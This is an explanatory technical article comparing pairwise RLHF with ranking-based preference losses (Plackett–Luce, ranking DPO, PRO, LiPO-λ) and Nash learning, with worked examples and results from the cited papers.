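# Preference ranking and Nash learning from human feedback as alternatives to pairwise RLHF

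## How models learn from pairwise comparisons, and what the alternatives claim to fix

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In the usual version, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model learns from these choices to score individual answers, and further training then pushes the language model towards answers that score well.

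Two groups of alternatives keep the human judgements but use them differently in training. Ranking methods train on an ordering of several answers. Nash learning from human feedback drops the score and looks for a language model that no rival model beats on average. Both began as repairs to the standard method, which this section describes first.

### Prompts, responses and policies

A prompt is the text a user gives a language model, and a response is one complete answer to it. The model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. The probability of the whole response is the product of these token probabilities. A language model therefore assigns a probability, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, to every possible response $y$ to every prompt $x$, and researchers who look at it this way call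 it a policy. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with coffee and tea as two possible responses. A policy might suggest coffee 60% of the time and tea 40%, and training changes those percentages.

A freshly pretrained model has learned to continue text from the internet, not to follow instructions. The usual first step in teaching it to follow them is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to a set of prompts and training raises the probability of those responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. The company hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage. The full process produced the InstructGPT models, and most later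 descriptions of RLHF follow it.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons not to rely on demonstrations alone. It is hard for a model that imitates people to outperform them, and someone who cannot write a good answer can often still recognise one. Writing a scoring rule by hand is no easier, because the rule tends to leave loopholes that training exploits. Learning from comparisons goes back at least to two papers from 2011, under the name of preference-based reinforcement learning. Researchers applied it to simulated robots and Atari games before language models.

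### From comparisons to scores

In the second stage of RLHF, the supervised model produces two or more responses to each prompt, and labellers say which they prefer. These judgements are noisy. In the InstructGPT project, two labellers agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time. The next step therefore needs a model of how probable each choice is.

The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each response has a score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

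$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a win rate of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the win rates unchanged, so a score has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that their labellers' demonstrations averaged 0.

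The assumption is strong. Suppose coffee beats tea 73% of the time and tea beats water 73% of the time. Each win rate corresponds to a score gap of about 1, so the gap between coffee and water is about 2, and the model must predict that coffee beats water 88% of the time. Nine responses form 36 pairs, each with its own win rate, but the model has only eight independent scores to produce them. In return, researchers can learn something about many pairs from a few comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the formula as a useful approximation that often works well.

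A reward model is a neural network that produces the score. It takes one prompt and one response and returns a single number. Training adjusts it to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the response that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one. Suppose the network currently scores coffee 1 point above tea. If the labeller chose coffee, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller chose tea, it is 1.31, and the update pulls the two scores together much harder. The network learns a function of the text, so it can also score responses that no labeller has seen. The third stage depends on this.

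### Maximising the score without drifting too far

In the third stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Pushing this to the limit is dangerous. The reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, and a policy free to roam will find strange responses that score well by mistake. The objective therefore subtracts a cost for moving away from a reference policy, normally the supervised model from the first stage:

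$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses, and the second is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses that the trained policy writes. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they move apart.

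For example, suppose the reference policy suggests coffee and tea half the time each, coffee scores 1 and tea 0, and $\beta = 1$. A policy identical to the reference has an average reward of 0.50 and no penalty. One that always suggests coffee has a reward of 1, but the penalty for departing from the reference is 0.69, which leaves 0.31. The best policy suggests coffee 73% of the time, for a reward of 0.62 after the penalty. If $\beta$ falls to 0.1, the penalty has little effect and the best policy suggests coffee more than 99.9% of the time.

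The optimum has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Each response's new probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model because it sums over every possible response, so engineers have to approach the optimum by trial and error.

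Practitioners have usually trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy, scores them and limits how far each update can move the policy. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues ran PPO on 31,000 prompts with $\beta = 0.02$. This stage requires the policy itself, the reference policy for the penalty, the reward model, and a value network that estimates the expected reward, which helps separate the quality of a response from the easiness of its prompt. The results were good enough to make the recipe standard. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

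### Removing the reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective by a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the formula for the optimal policy and solved it for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the response. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a score that any policy already carries with it: the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference policy does, times $\beta$. Putting this score into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

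$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the labeller preferred coffee. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both scores are 0, the implied win rate is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the coffee response and halves that of the tea response, the scores become 0.07 and −0.07, the implied win rate rises to 53%, and the loss falls to 0.63. To imply a win rate of 73%, the policy must multiply the odds of coffee against tea by about 22,000, the same tilt that the KL-penalised optimum requires at this $\beta$. Over a hundred tokens, a change of about 10% in the probability of each token is enough, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities.

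DPO therefore trains on a fixed set of labelled pairs, as ordinary supervised learning does, without a separate reward model, a value network, or sampling from the policy during training. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the current scores put in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. But Xiao and colleagues cite later studies in which reinforcement learning with a reward model did better than DPO, perhaps because it trains on fresh responses from the current policy, while DPO trains on old ones. DPO changes the training procedure but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption that every response has one score.

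### The rankings behind the pairs

Some RLHF datasets are collected as pairs and others as rankings. In the dialogue data that Anthropic released, which Rafailov and colleagues used, each conversation ends in two responses and a label for the preferred one. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked each labeller to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. This made collection faster because a labeller could read the prompt once and produce many comparisons.

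The team then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts, which would give roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. The true number is lower because the labelling interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, and the team dropped tied pairs before training.

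At first the team shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Each response in a ranking of $K$ appears in $K-1$ pairs, so the network trained on the same text repeatedly. The team then treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single item in the training batch and averaged the loss over them. This also saved computation, since the network had to score each response only once. Although the data were rankings, the loss was still a sum over pairs, and it did not record that the 36 pairs came from one person's ordering of nine responses.

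### Five objections

The papers that propose ranking methods, Nash learning or other replacements for this pipeline make five main claims against it.

1. Splitting a ranking into pairs loses information. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, argue that a model trained on separate pairs never sees how a response stands against the whole field, and Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, make a similar complaint; both train on the ordering as a whole, Song's group with a loss that closely resembles the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings.

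2. One score per response cannot represent a cycle, in which a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, would replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and returns the probability that the first one wins.

3. Maximising reward collapses the policy onto one response and ignores minorities. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, Xiao and colleagues point out, a policy that maximises reward alone will always give the first, and they argue that a KL penalty does not reliably prevent this; Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, expect more varied responses from Nash learning.

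4. The learned reward depends on which pairs the dataset happens to contain. Munos and colleagues argue that a score is a hidden comparison with the other responses in the training data, and Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting Bradley–Terry weights each pair by how often it occurs.

5. Reinforcement learning is complex and unstable. Rafailov and colleagues and Song and colleagues both give this as a reason to train on preferences directly, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, add the cost of building a separate reward model.

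## Training on a full ranking with the Plackett–Luce model

The InstructGPT method splits each ranking into pairs and fits each pair as a separate judgement. The Plackett–Luce model instead assigns a probability to the whole ranking, so a reward model or a policy can train on the ranking without splitting it. The model takes its name from Luce's theory of individual choice (1959) and Plackett's analysis of permutations (1975).

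### A ranking as a series of choices

Plackett–Luce treats a ranking as the result of repeated choice. The labeller picks the best of all $K$ responses, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and continues until one is left. Each response has a score, and its chance of being the next pick is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all remaining scores. Multiplying the picks together gives the probability of the ranking:

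$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y_k)\big)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp\big(r(x,y_j)\big)}$$

The product stops at $K-1$ because the last response has no competitor.

If three responses A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. A comes first with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.665. Of the remaining two, B comes first with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.731. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

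| Order | First pick | Second pick | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.665 | 0.731 | 0.486 |
| B, A, C | 0.245 | 0.881 | 0.216 |
| A, C, B | 0.665 | 0.269 | 0.179 |
| C, A, B | 0.090 | 0.731 | 0.066 |
| B, C, A | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.029 |
| C, B, A | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.024 |

With only two responses, the product has a single factor, the Bradley–Terry formula. Bradley–Terry also holds for every pair inside a longer ranking. In the table, the probabilities of the three rows that rank A above B add up to 0.731, the Bradley–Terry win rate for a score gap of 1. The reason is that Plackett–Luce describes the rankings of a labeller who perceives each score with an independent random error and then sorts the results. The errors must follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. The difference between two Gumbel errors follows the logistic curve, so the probability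 that one response ranks above another depends only on the gap between their scores.

Like Bradley–Terry, Plackett–Luce cannot represent a cycle, because it gives each response a single score. If A beats B and B beats C by majority, A has the highest score and must also beat C. Training on longer rankings does not help. Suppose a third of labellers rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of labellers then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best Plackett–Luce fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

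### One ranking or three pairs

The InstructGPT method would fit A over B, A over C and B over C separately. The product of their Bradley–Terry probabilities is 0.731 × 0.881 × 0.731 = 0.471, close to the 0.486 above. The losses are 0.75 for the three pairs and 0.72 for the ranking.

But the product, 0.471, is not the probability of any ranking, because it treats the three comparisons as independent, as if three different people had made them. Independent comparisons can form a cycle, which one person's ranking cannot, and at these scores the two possible cycles account for 13% of the probability. According to *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), one ranking of $K$ responses under Plackett–Luce yields $K/2$ independent comparisons, rounded down, from pairs that have no response in common. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs but yields only 4 independent comparisons.

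The two losses also move the scores differently. Suppose all three scores start equal and the labeller ranks A first, B second and C third. The pairwise loss pushes A up by 1 unit, pushes C down by 1 and leaves B unchanged. The Plackett–Luce loss pushes A up by 0.67 and B up by 0.17, and pushes C down by 0.83. C moves the most because it lost both rounds. The two losses need about the same amount of compute.

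### How much more a full ranking can teach

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, mathematically compared the two ways of fitting. A K-wise comparison is a ranking of $K$ responses. They assumed that rankings follow Plackett–Luce and that the true score is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. Fitting the weights resembles training only the last layer of a reward model.

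Under these assumptions, both fits converge on the true weights, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ rankings, so InstructGPT's shortcut of splitting each ranking into pairs is sound. The error bound for the full-ranking fit has an extra factor of $K^2$, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a loose proof. With enough data, the full-ranking fit is more accurate because it is the maximum-likelihood estimate, which has the lowest attainable asymptotic variance, while splitting the ranking gives a higher variance. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, with three features and up to 500 rankings, the full-ranking fit had the smaller error, by a wider margin for nine responses than for four.

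How large is the gain? The variance formulas give an exact answer in the simplest case, where labellers repeatedly rank the same $K$ equally good responses and each response has its own free score. Splitting the rankings then multiplies the variance by

$$\frac{4(K+1)(K-H_K)}{3K(K-1)}, \qquad H_K = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{K}$$

This comes to 1.04 for three responses, 1.06 for four and 1.14 for nine, and it never exceeds 4/3. A team that splits rankings of nine responses would need about 14% more rankings to reach the same precision. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, the penalty is below 10% for every gap between two responses. The saving from using full rankings is modest, but worth having when labels are expensive.

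Training on full rankings also assumes that Plackett–Luce describes whole rankings correctly, which is a stronger assumption than Bradley–Terry makes about pairs. Suppose A and A′ are paraphrases of one answer. Half the labellers rank both above B, the other half rank both below it, and everyone orders the paraphrases at random. Every pair then splits evenly, and the pairwise fit correctly gives all three responses the same score. The full-ranking fit scores the paraphrases 0.25 above B and predicts that A beats B 56% of the time. It errs because Plackett–Luce treats labellers' judgements of the three responses as varying independently, while their judgements of the paraphrases vary together. Responses sampled from a single policy are often close to paraphrases.

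Under Plackett–Luce, the benefit of comparing a larger group of items comes from the order below the winner. Two papers show this for bandit problems, in which a learner chooses what to compare next. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves that a learner who sees only the winner of each group needs about as many queries to find the best item as one who compares pairs, however large the group. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) finds that seeing a ranking of the top $m$ items speeds up learning by a factor of $m$.

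Human annotators have to produce the ranking, and the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this is more demanding than comparing pairs. Zhu and colleagues cite advice from 2003 to compare no more than seven options at a time, but InstructGPT's labellers ranked up to nine.

Accurate scores do not guarantee a good policy either. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible responses in which a policy that always picks the highest estimated score falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it learns from. This happens because the data rarely cover some responses, whose scores can then be badly wrong. A policy that picks the highest score after lowering each one for its uncertainty approaches the best policy. The same failure can occur with rankings, so a better ranking loss does not remove the need for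 something like the KL penalty.

### The ranking version of DPO

DPO extends to rankings by the substitution that it uses for pairs. Write $s_k$ for its score of the $k$-th response, leaving out the term that depends only on the prompt:

$$s_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_k \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k \mid x)}$$

The omitted term cancels here too, and the loss for one ranking is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp(s_j)}$$

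At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so all scores are 0. Each of the six possible orders of three responses has probability 1/6, and the loss is 1.79. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the probability of A, leaves that of B unchanged and halves that of C. The scores become 0.07, 0 and −0.07, the probability of the correct order (A, B, C) rises to 18.5%, and the loss falls to 1.69.

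The loss depends only on how the responses compare with one another, so it can improve while all three become less probable, as long as A falls the least. The lost probability then goes to responses outside the dataset. Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) ran into a problem of this kind in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, when they trained models that describe videos. They had to add an ordinary next-token loss, which rewards a model for reproducing given text, to stop the models' ability to write from collapsing.

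### Preference Ranking Optimization

Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), which Song and colleagues published in 2023, uses the same repeated choice with a different score. Where DPO measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, PRO takes the policy's average log-probability per token:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Averaging keeps longer responses from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. If every token has probability 0.5, a response of 10 tokens has a total log-probability of −6.9 and one of 100 tokens has −69, but both average −0.69 per token. The formula has no reference policy, which saves the memory a second model would need but also means that PRO has no KL penalty.

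The ranking part of the loss compares the best response with all the others, drops it, compares the second with those below it, and so on:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} \exp(s_i)}$$

The exponential of a PRO score is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. If these means are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for A, B and C, comparing A with B and C gives 0.5/1.2 = 0.417, and comparing B with C gives 0.4/0.7 = 0.571. The loss is the negative log of the product of these two values, which is 1.44.

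To keep the text fluent, Song and colleagues added the supervised fine-tuning loss on the top-ranked response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

They set the weight $\lambda$ to $0.05(n-1)^2$, which is 0.05 for two responses, 0.2 for three and 0.8 for five.

The last component adjusts the comparisons for how much better one response is than another. A plain ranking loss uses only the order, so a response that narrowly lost counts the same as one that lost badly. (LiPO addresses a similar weakness by weighting pairs.) PRO uses the scores $r_\phi$ of a separate reward model to set a temperature for each comparison:

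$$\mathcal{T}_k^i = \frac{1}{r_\phi(x,y_k) - r_\phi(x,y_i)} \;\; \text{for } i > k, \qquad \mathcal{T}_k^k = \min_{i>k} \mathcal{T}_k^i$$

Each $s_i$ in the $k$-th term is then divided by $\mathcal{T}_k^i$, which amounts to multiplying it by the reward gap.

If the reward model scores the same three responses 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, B is nearly as good as A. Without temperatures, the first term pushes B's score down with a force of 0.33 and C's with 0.25, because the policy currently gives B a higher probability. With temperatures, the forces are 0.04 on B and 0.13 on C, so the clearly worse response is pushed about three times as hard. The temperatures were designed to have this effect, but the published formula achieves it only when the gaps are small. If the reward scores are 2, 1 and 0, the forces are 0.54 on B and 0.24 on C, so B is again pushed harder, although its reward is closer to A's.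 This happens because PRO's scores are negative, so multiplying one by a large gap shrinks its exponential.

### What improved PRO's results

Song and colleagues tested PRO on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 Meta model that is now several generations old. Their data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of paired dialogue responses. To get longer rankings, they added a response from another model, either Alpaca-7B (a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions) or ChatGPT. They used one reward model to help prepare the training data and a different one to score the results from 0 to 100.

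| Training data | Supervised fine-tuning on the top response | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two original responses | 48.83 | 52.75 | 55.35 |
| With an added Alpaca response | 57.66 | 59.27 | 58.72 |
| With an added ChatGPT response | 63.83 | 64.10 | 67.97 |

PRO scored highest of the three methods in two of the three rows and slightly below DPO in the third. Song and colleagues concluded that longer rankings improve results, but several details of the experiments suggest a different explanation.

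The first row contains no rankings longer than a pair, so PRO's lead of 2.60 points over DPO there must come from its other differences, such as the length-normalised score, the supervised loss or the absence of a reference policy. According to the survey of DPO methods by Liu and colleagues, a related method called RRHF also uses length-normalised log-probabilities and a supervised loss on the best response, but it compares the responses pair by pair. RRHF trailed PRO by 3.10 points with two responses, 3.33 with the Alpaca response and 4.85 with the ChatGPT response, so most of the gap was already present when the rankings were only pairs.

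The added responses also improved the training data. Adding ChatGPT's response to the other two raised the score of supervised fine-tuning by 15.00 points, even though this method trains only on the top-ranked response, and raised PRO's score by 12.62. ChatGPT scored 68.48 on the same test, so a model that learned to imitate its answers would be expected to score well.

Song and colleagues had the training reward model score and re-sort every response in these longer rankings, including the two that people had already compared, because sorting them by hand would have taken too much time and money. The experiments with three or more responses therefore show how well a policy can learn a reward model's ordering, but not whether it would learn as much from people's rankings, with their ties and disagreements.

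The most direct evidence comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method at a time.

| Version of PRO | Two responses | With Alpaca | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |
| First ranking term only | – | 58.11 | 67.75 |
| No supervised loss | 53.25 | 59.71 | 67.84 |
| No temperature | 55.04 | 58.40 | 68.40 |
| Neither supervised loss nor temperature | 46.17 | 32.33 | 43.16 |

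Removing every ranking term after the first lowered PRO's score by 0.61 points with the Alpaca response and 0.22 with the ChatGPT response. Adding those responses had raised the score by 3.37 and 12.62 points, respectively, so most of the gain did not come from ordering the lower ranks. A ranking of three responses has only one later term, which compares the second with the third, and the ablation did not cover longer rankings.

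This seems to conflict with the bandit results, in which all the benefit of a larger group came from the order below the winner, but the two situations differ. A bandit learner ranks the same items repeatedly, and each noisy ranking refines their scores. In PRO's data, each prompt has its own responses, and adding a third can also change which response the model learns to imitate.

PRO's supervised loss and temperature, which have little to do with ranking, mattered far more. Removing both lowered the reward of the model trained with ChatGPT responses from 67.97 to 43.16 and its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, from 23.07 to 6.25. Removing only one did little harm to the reward.

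Song and colleagues also extended the rankings to five responses, and the scores generally rose. Adding more ChatGPT responses kept helping, while Alpaca responses after the first added little. In rankings of four, including one response from the weaker model Curie and one from Alpaca worked better than including two from Alpaca, which they attributed to variety among the bad examples. Adding samples from the model in training lowered the reward on two of the three datasets and raised it by 0.39 on the third. In all these tests, the content of the responses changed along with the length of the ranking.

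Human judges evaluated only the version of PRO trained on the original pairs, not the versions trained on longer rankings. Three annotators compared its answers with the dataset's preferred answers and recorded 22.5% wins, 56.25% ties and 21.25% losses. GPT-4 judged the same samples and reported 55% wins, 4% ties and 41% losses. The human result is a draw, which is respectable for a 7-billion-parameter model, but the evaluation did not compare PRO with DPO.

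### Later tests of the Plackett–Luce loss

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) tests the loss fairly by keeping the rankings fixed and changing only how training uses them. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can read images, ranked three, four or five pictures of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to finishing a task. One reward model learned from the whole ranking through Plackett–Luce, and another learned from all the pairs in it through Bradley–Terry. The experiment covered three tasks at three ranking lengths, with five training runs for each method.

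The Plackett–Luce version had the higher average success rate in three of the nine comparisons and the pairwise version in six. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest lead for Plackett–Luce, 26% against 7% at pressing a button, had a corrected p-value of 0.405. Only a large effect is detectable with five runs, so a saving of 5% or 10% could easily have gone unnoticed. Katkuri and colleagues also describe work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who proved that longer rankings can reduce the amount of data needed if the learner chooses informative items, though they also found that splitting the rankings into pairs ran faster and gave better results in practice.

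Evidence from language models is slightly more favourable. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, trained models on sets of five responses, again ranked by a reward model. They measured how closely each policy's probabilities reproduced that order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Ranking DPO scored higher than pairwise DPO on all three models they reported: 0.113 against 0.100, 0.047 against 0.042, and 0.453 against 0.448. The second difference is within the variation between training runs. Both methods took the same number of training steps, but a ranking of five becomes ten pairs, so the pairwise run may have covered fewer prompts.

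Blume and colleagues used no reward model. They started from an accurate video description and had a language model insert one error at a time, keeping the earlier errors, so that each version was worse than the last. People preferred the descriptions from ranking DPO to those from pairwise DPO 56% of the time, but the pairwise version had trained on only the top two descriptions, which gave it less data. Against a closer control, which used every description but only compared the best one with the rest, people preferred ranking DPO 53% of the time. Each comparison covered 100 videos, too few to distinguish either figure from an even split. An AI judge also scored ranking DPO higher, usually by about 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

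Losses not based on Plackett–Luce can also use a full ranking. Haldar and colleagues compared ranking DPO with three other ranking losses. They measured how often each trained model's answers beat those of its starting model, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Ranking DPO had the lowest win rate on all four models, from 49% to 69%. One of the team's own losses, which gives more weight to comparisons between responses far apart in the ranking, had win rates from 55% to 95%.

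## Weighting the pairs in a ranking, and whether rankings beat pairs

Plackett–Luce is one of many ways to turn a ranking into a training loss. Search engine researchers have studied this problem, called learning to rank, for more than twenty years. In *LiPO*, Liu and colleagues applied losses from that field to language models and found that Plackett–Luce was not the best. The method they recommend, LiPO-λ, compares responses in pairs but weights each pair according to the rest of the list.

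### Responses as documents

LiPO ranks the responses to a prompt the way a search engine ranks documents for a query, by scoring each one and sorting by score. The score $s_i$ of a response is the one that DPO uses. Each response also has a quality label $\psi_i$ between 0 and 1. Training changes the policy to make the scores agree better with the labels, and each known method uses a different measure of disagreement.

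The simplest losses use each response separately, for instance by penalising the squared difference between its score and its label. Pairwise losses use every pair in which one response has a higher label than the other. DPO on all pairs sums $\log(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)})$ over these pairs, where $s_i$ is the score of the better response and $s_j$ is the score of the other. SLiC (2023) replaces this with the hinge loss $\max(0,\, 1-(s_i-s_j))$, which is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. The DPO loss keeps pushing the scores apart, but more weakly as the gap grows. RRHF also uses a hinge loss, on every pair in a list ranked by a reward model. Ranking DPO uses the Plackett–Luce probability of the complete order.

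The pairwise and Plackett–Luce losses use only the order of the labels. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two lists of three responses. The first has labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, so it contains an excellent response and a terrible one. The second has labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, which is nearly a three-way tie. Plackett–Luce gives both lists the same loss and pushes the scores apart equally hard, even though the order in the second may be just noise.

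### How LiPO-λ weights a pair

LiPO-λ multiplies the DPO loss of each pair by a weight from LambdaLoss, a method developed for search:

$$\Delta_{i,j} = |G_i - G_j| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{D(\tau(i))} - \frac{1}{D(\tau(j))}\right|, \qquad G_i = 2^{\psi_i}-1, \qquad D(\tau) = \log(1+\tau)$$

The gain $G_i$ grows with the label, so a pair gets more weight when its two responses differ clearly in quality. The position $\tau(i)$ is the response's rank under the policy's current scores, with 1 at the top. The rank discount $D$ gives more weight to differences near the top of the list than near the bottom.

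Suppose A, B and C have the labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and the policy currently puts B first, A second and C third. With base-2 logarithms, the gains are 0.986, 0.414 and 0.007. The values of $1/D$ for the three positions are 1, 0.631 and 0.5. The weight on the pair A and B is therefore

$$|0.986 - 0.414| \times |0.631 - 1| = 0.572 \times 0.369 = 0.211$$

| Pair | Weight with labels 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | Weight with labels 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 |
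|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.211 | 0.0036 |
| A and C | 0.128 | 0.0026 |
| B and C | 0.204 | 0.0049 |

In the near-tie, the weight on A and B is about 58 times smaller, so that prompt hardly affects the update. Changing the logarithm's base would multiply every weight by the same constant.

LiPO-λ weights each pair by how much swapping its two responses would change the ordering's discounted cumulative gain, a measure of ranking quality used in search engineering. This gain is the sum of $G_i/D(\tau(i))$ over the list. For the order B, A, C it is 1.040. Swapping A and B raises it to 1.251, so the pair's weight is the difference, 0.211. In a list of eight, the discount alone makes a pair in the top two positions count about 21 times as much as a pair in the bottom two.

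### What LiPO's experiments compared

Liu and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter policy on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering users in Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. The policy generated eight responses to each prompt. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, trained on human comparisons, then compared every pair of responses, and each response's label was its average win rate over the list. All the methods trained on the same lists, and the pairwise ones used every pair. An AI judge, Google's PaLM 2, compared the trained policies' responses with the datasets' target responses.

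| Loss | Method | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on single responses | – | 39.9% | 22.0% |
| Hinge on all pairs | SLiC | 67.2% | 42.1% |
| Logistic on all pairs | Pairwise DPO | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett–Luce | Ranking DPO | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| Weighted logistic on all pairs | LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% |

Ranking DPO did no better than pairwise DPO. LiPO-λ beat both on dialogue by more than the margin of error (about one percentage point on each figure), but its lead on summaries was within that margin. LiPO-λ led on both tasks when the 11-billion-parameter preference model judged the outputs, but that model was also used to label the training data and select the checkpoint. Liu and colleagues tested versions of the weight with either the gain difference or the discount difference replaced by a constant, and the complete weight worked best on both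 tasks.

Human raters compared a summary from each of the three methods and picked LiPO-λ's as the best 40% of the time, against 19% for pairwise DPO and 16% for ranking DPO. On dialogue the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. The advantage shrank with an 11-billion-parameter policy. Raters chose LiPO-λ's summaries 27% of the time and pairwise DPO's 25%, and the gap the AI judge measured on dialogue fell from 3.1 points to 1.0. These results give little reason to expect a big gain on current models, which are far larger.

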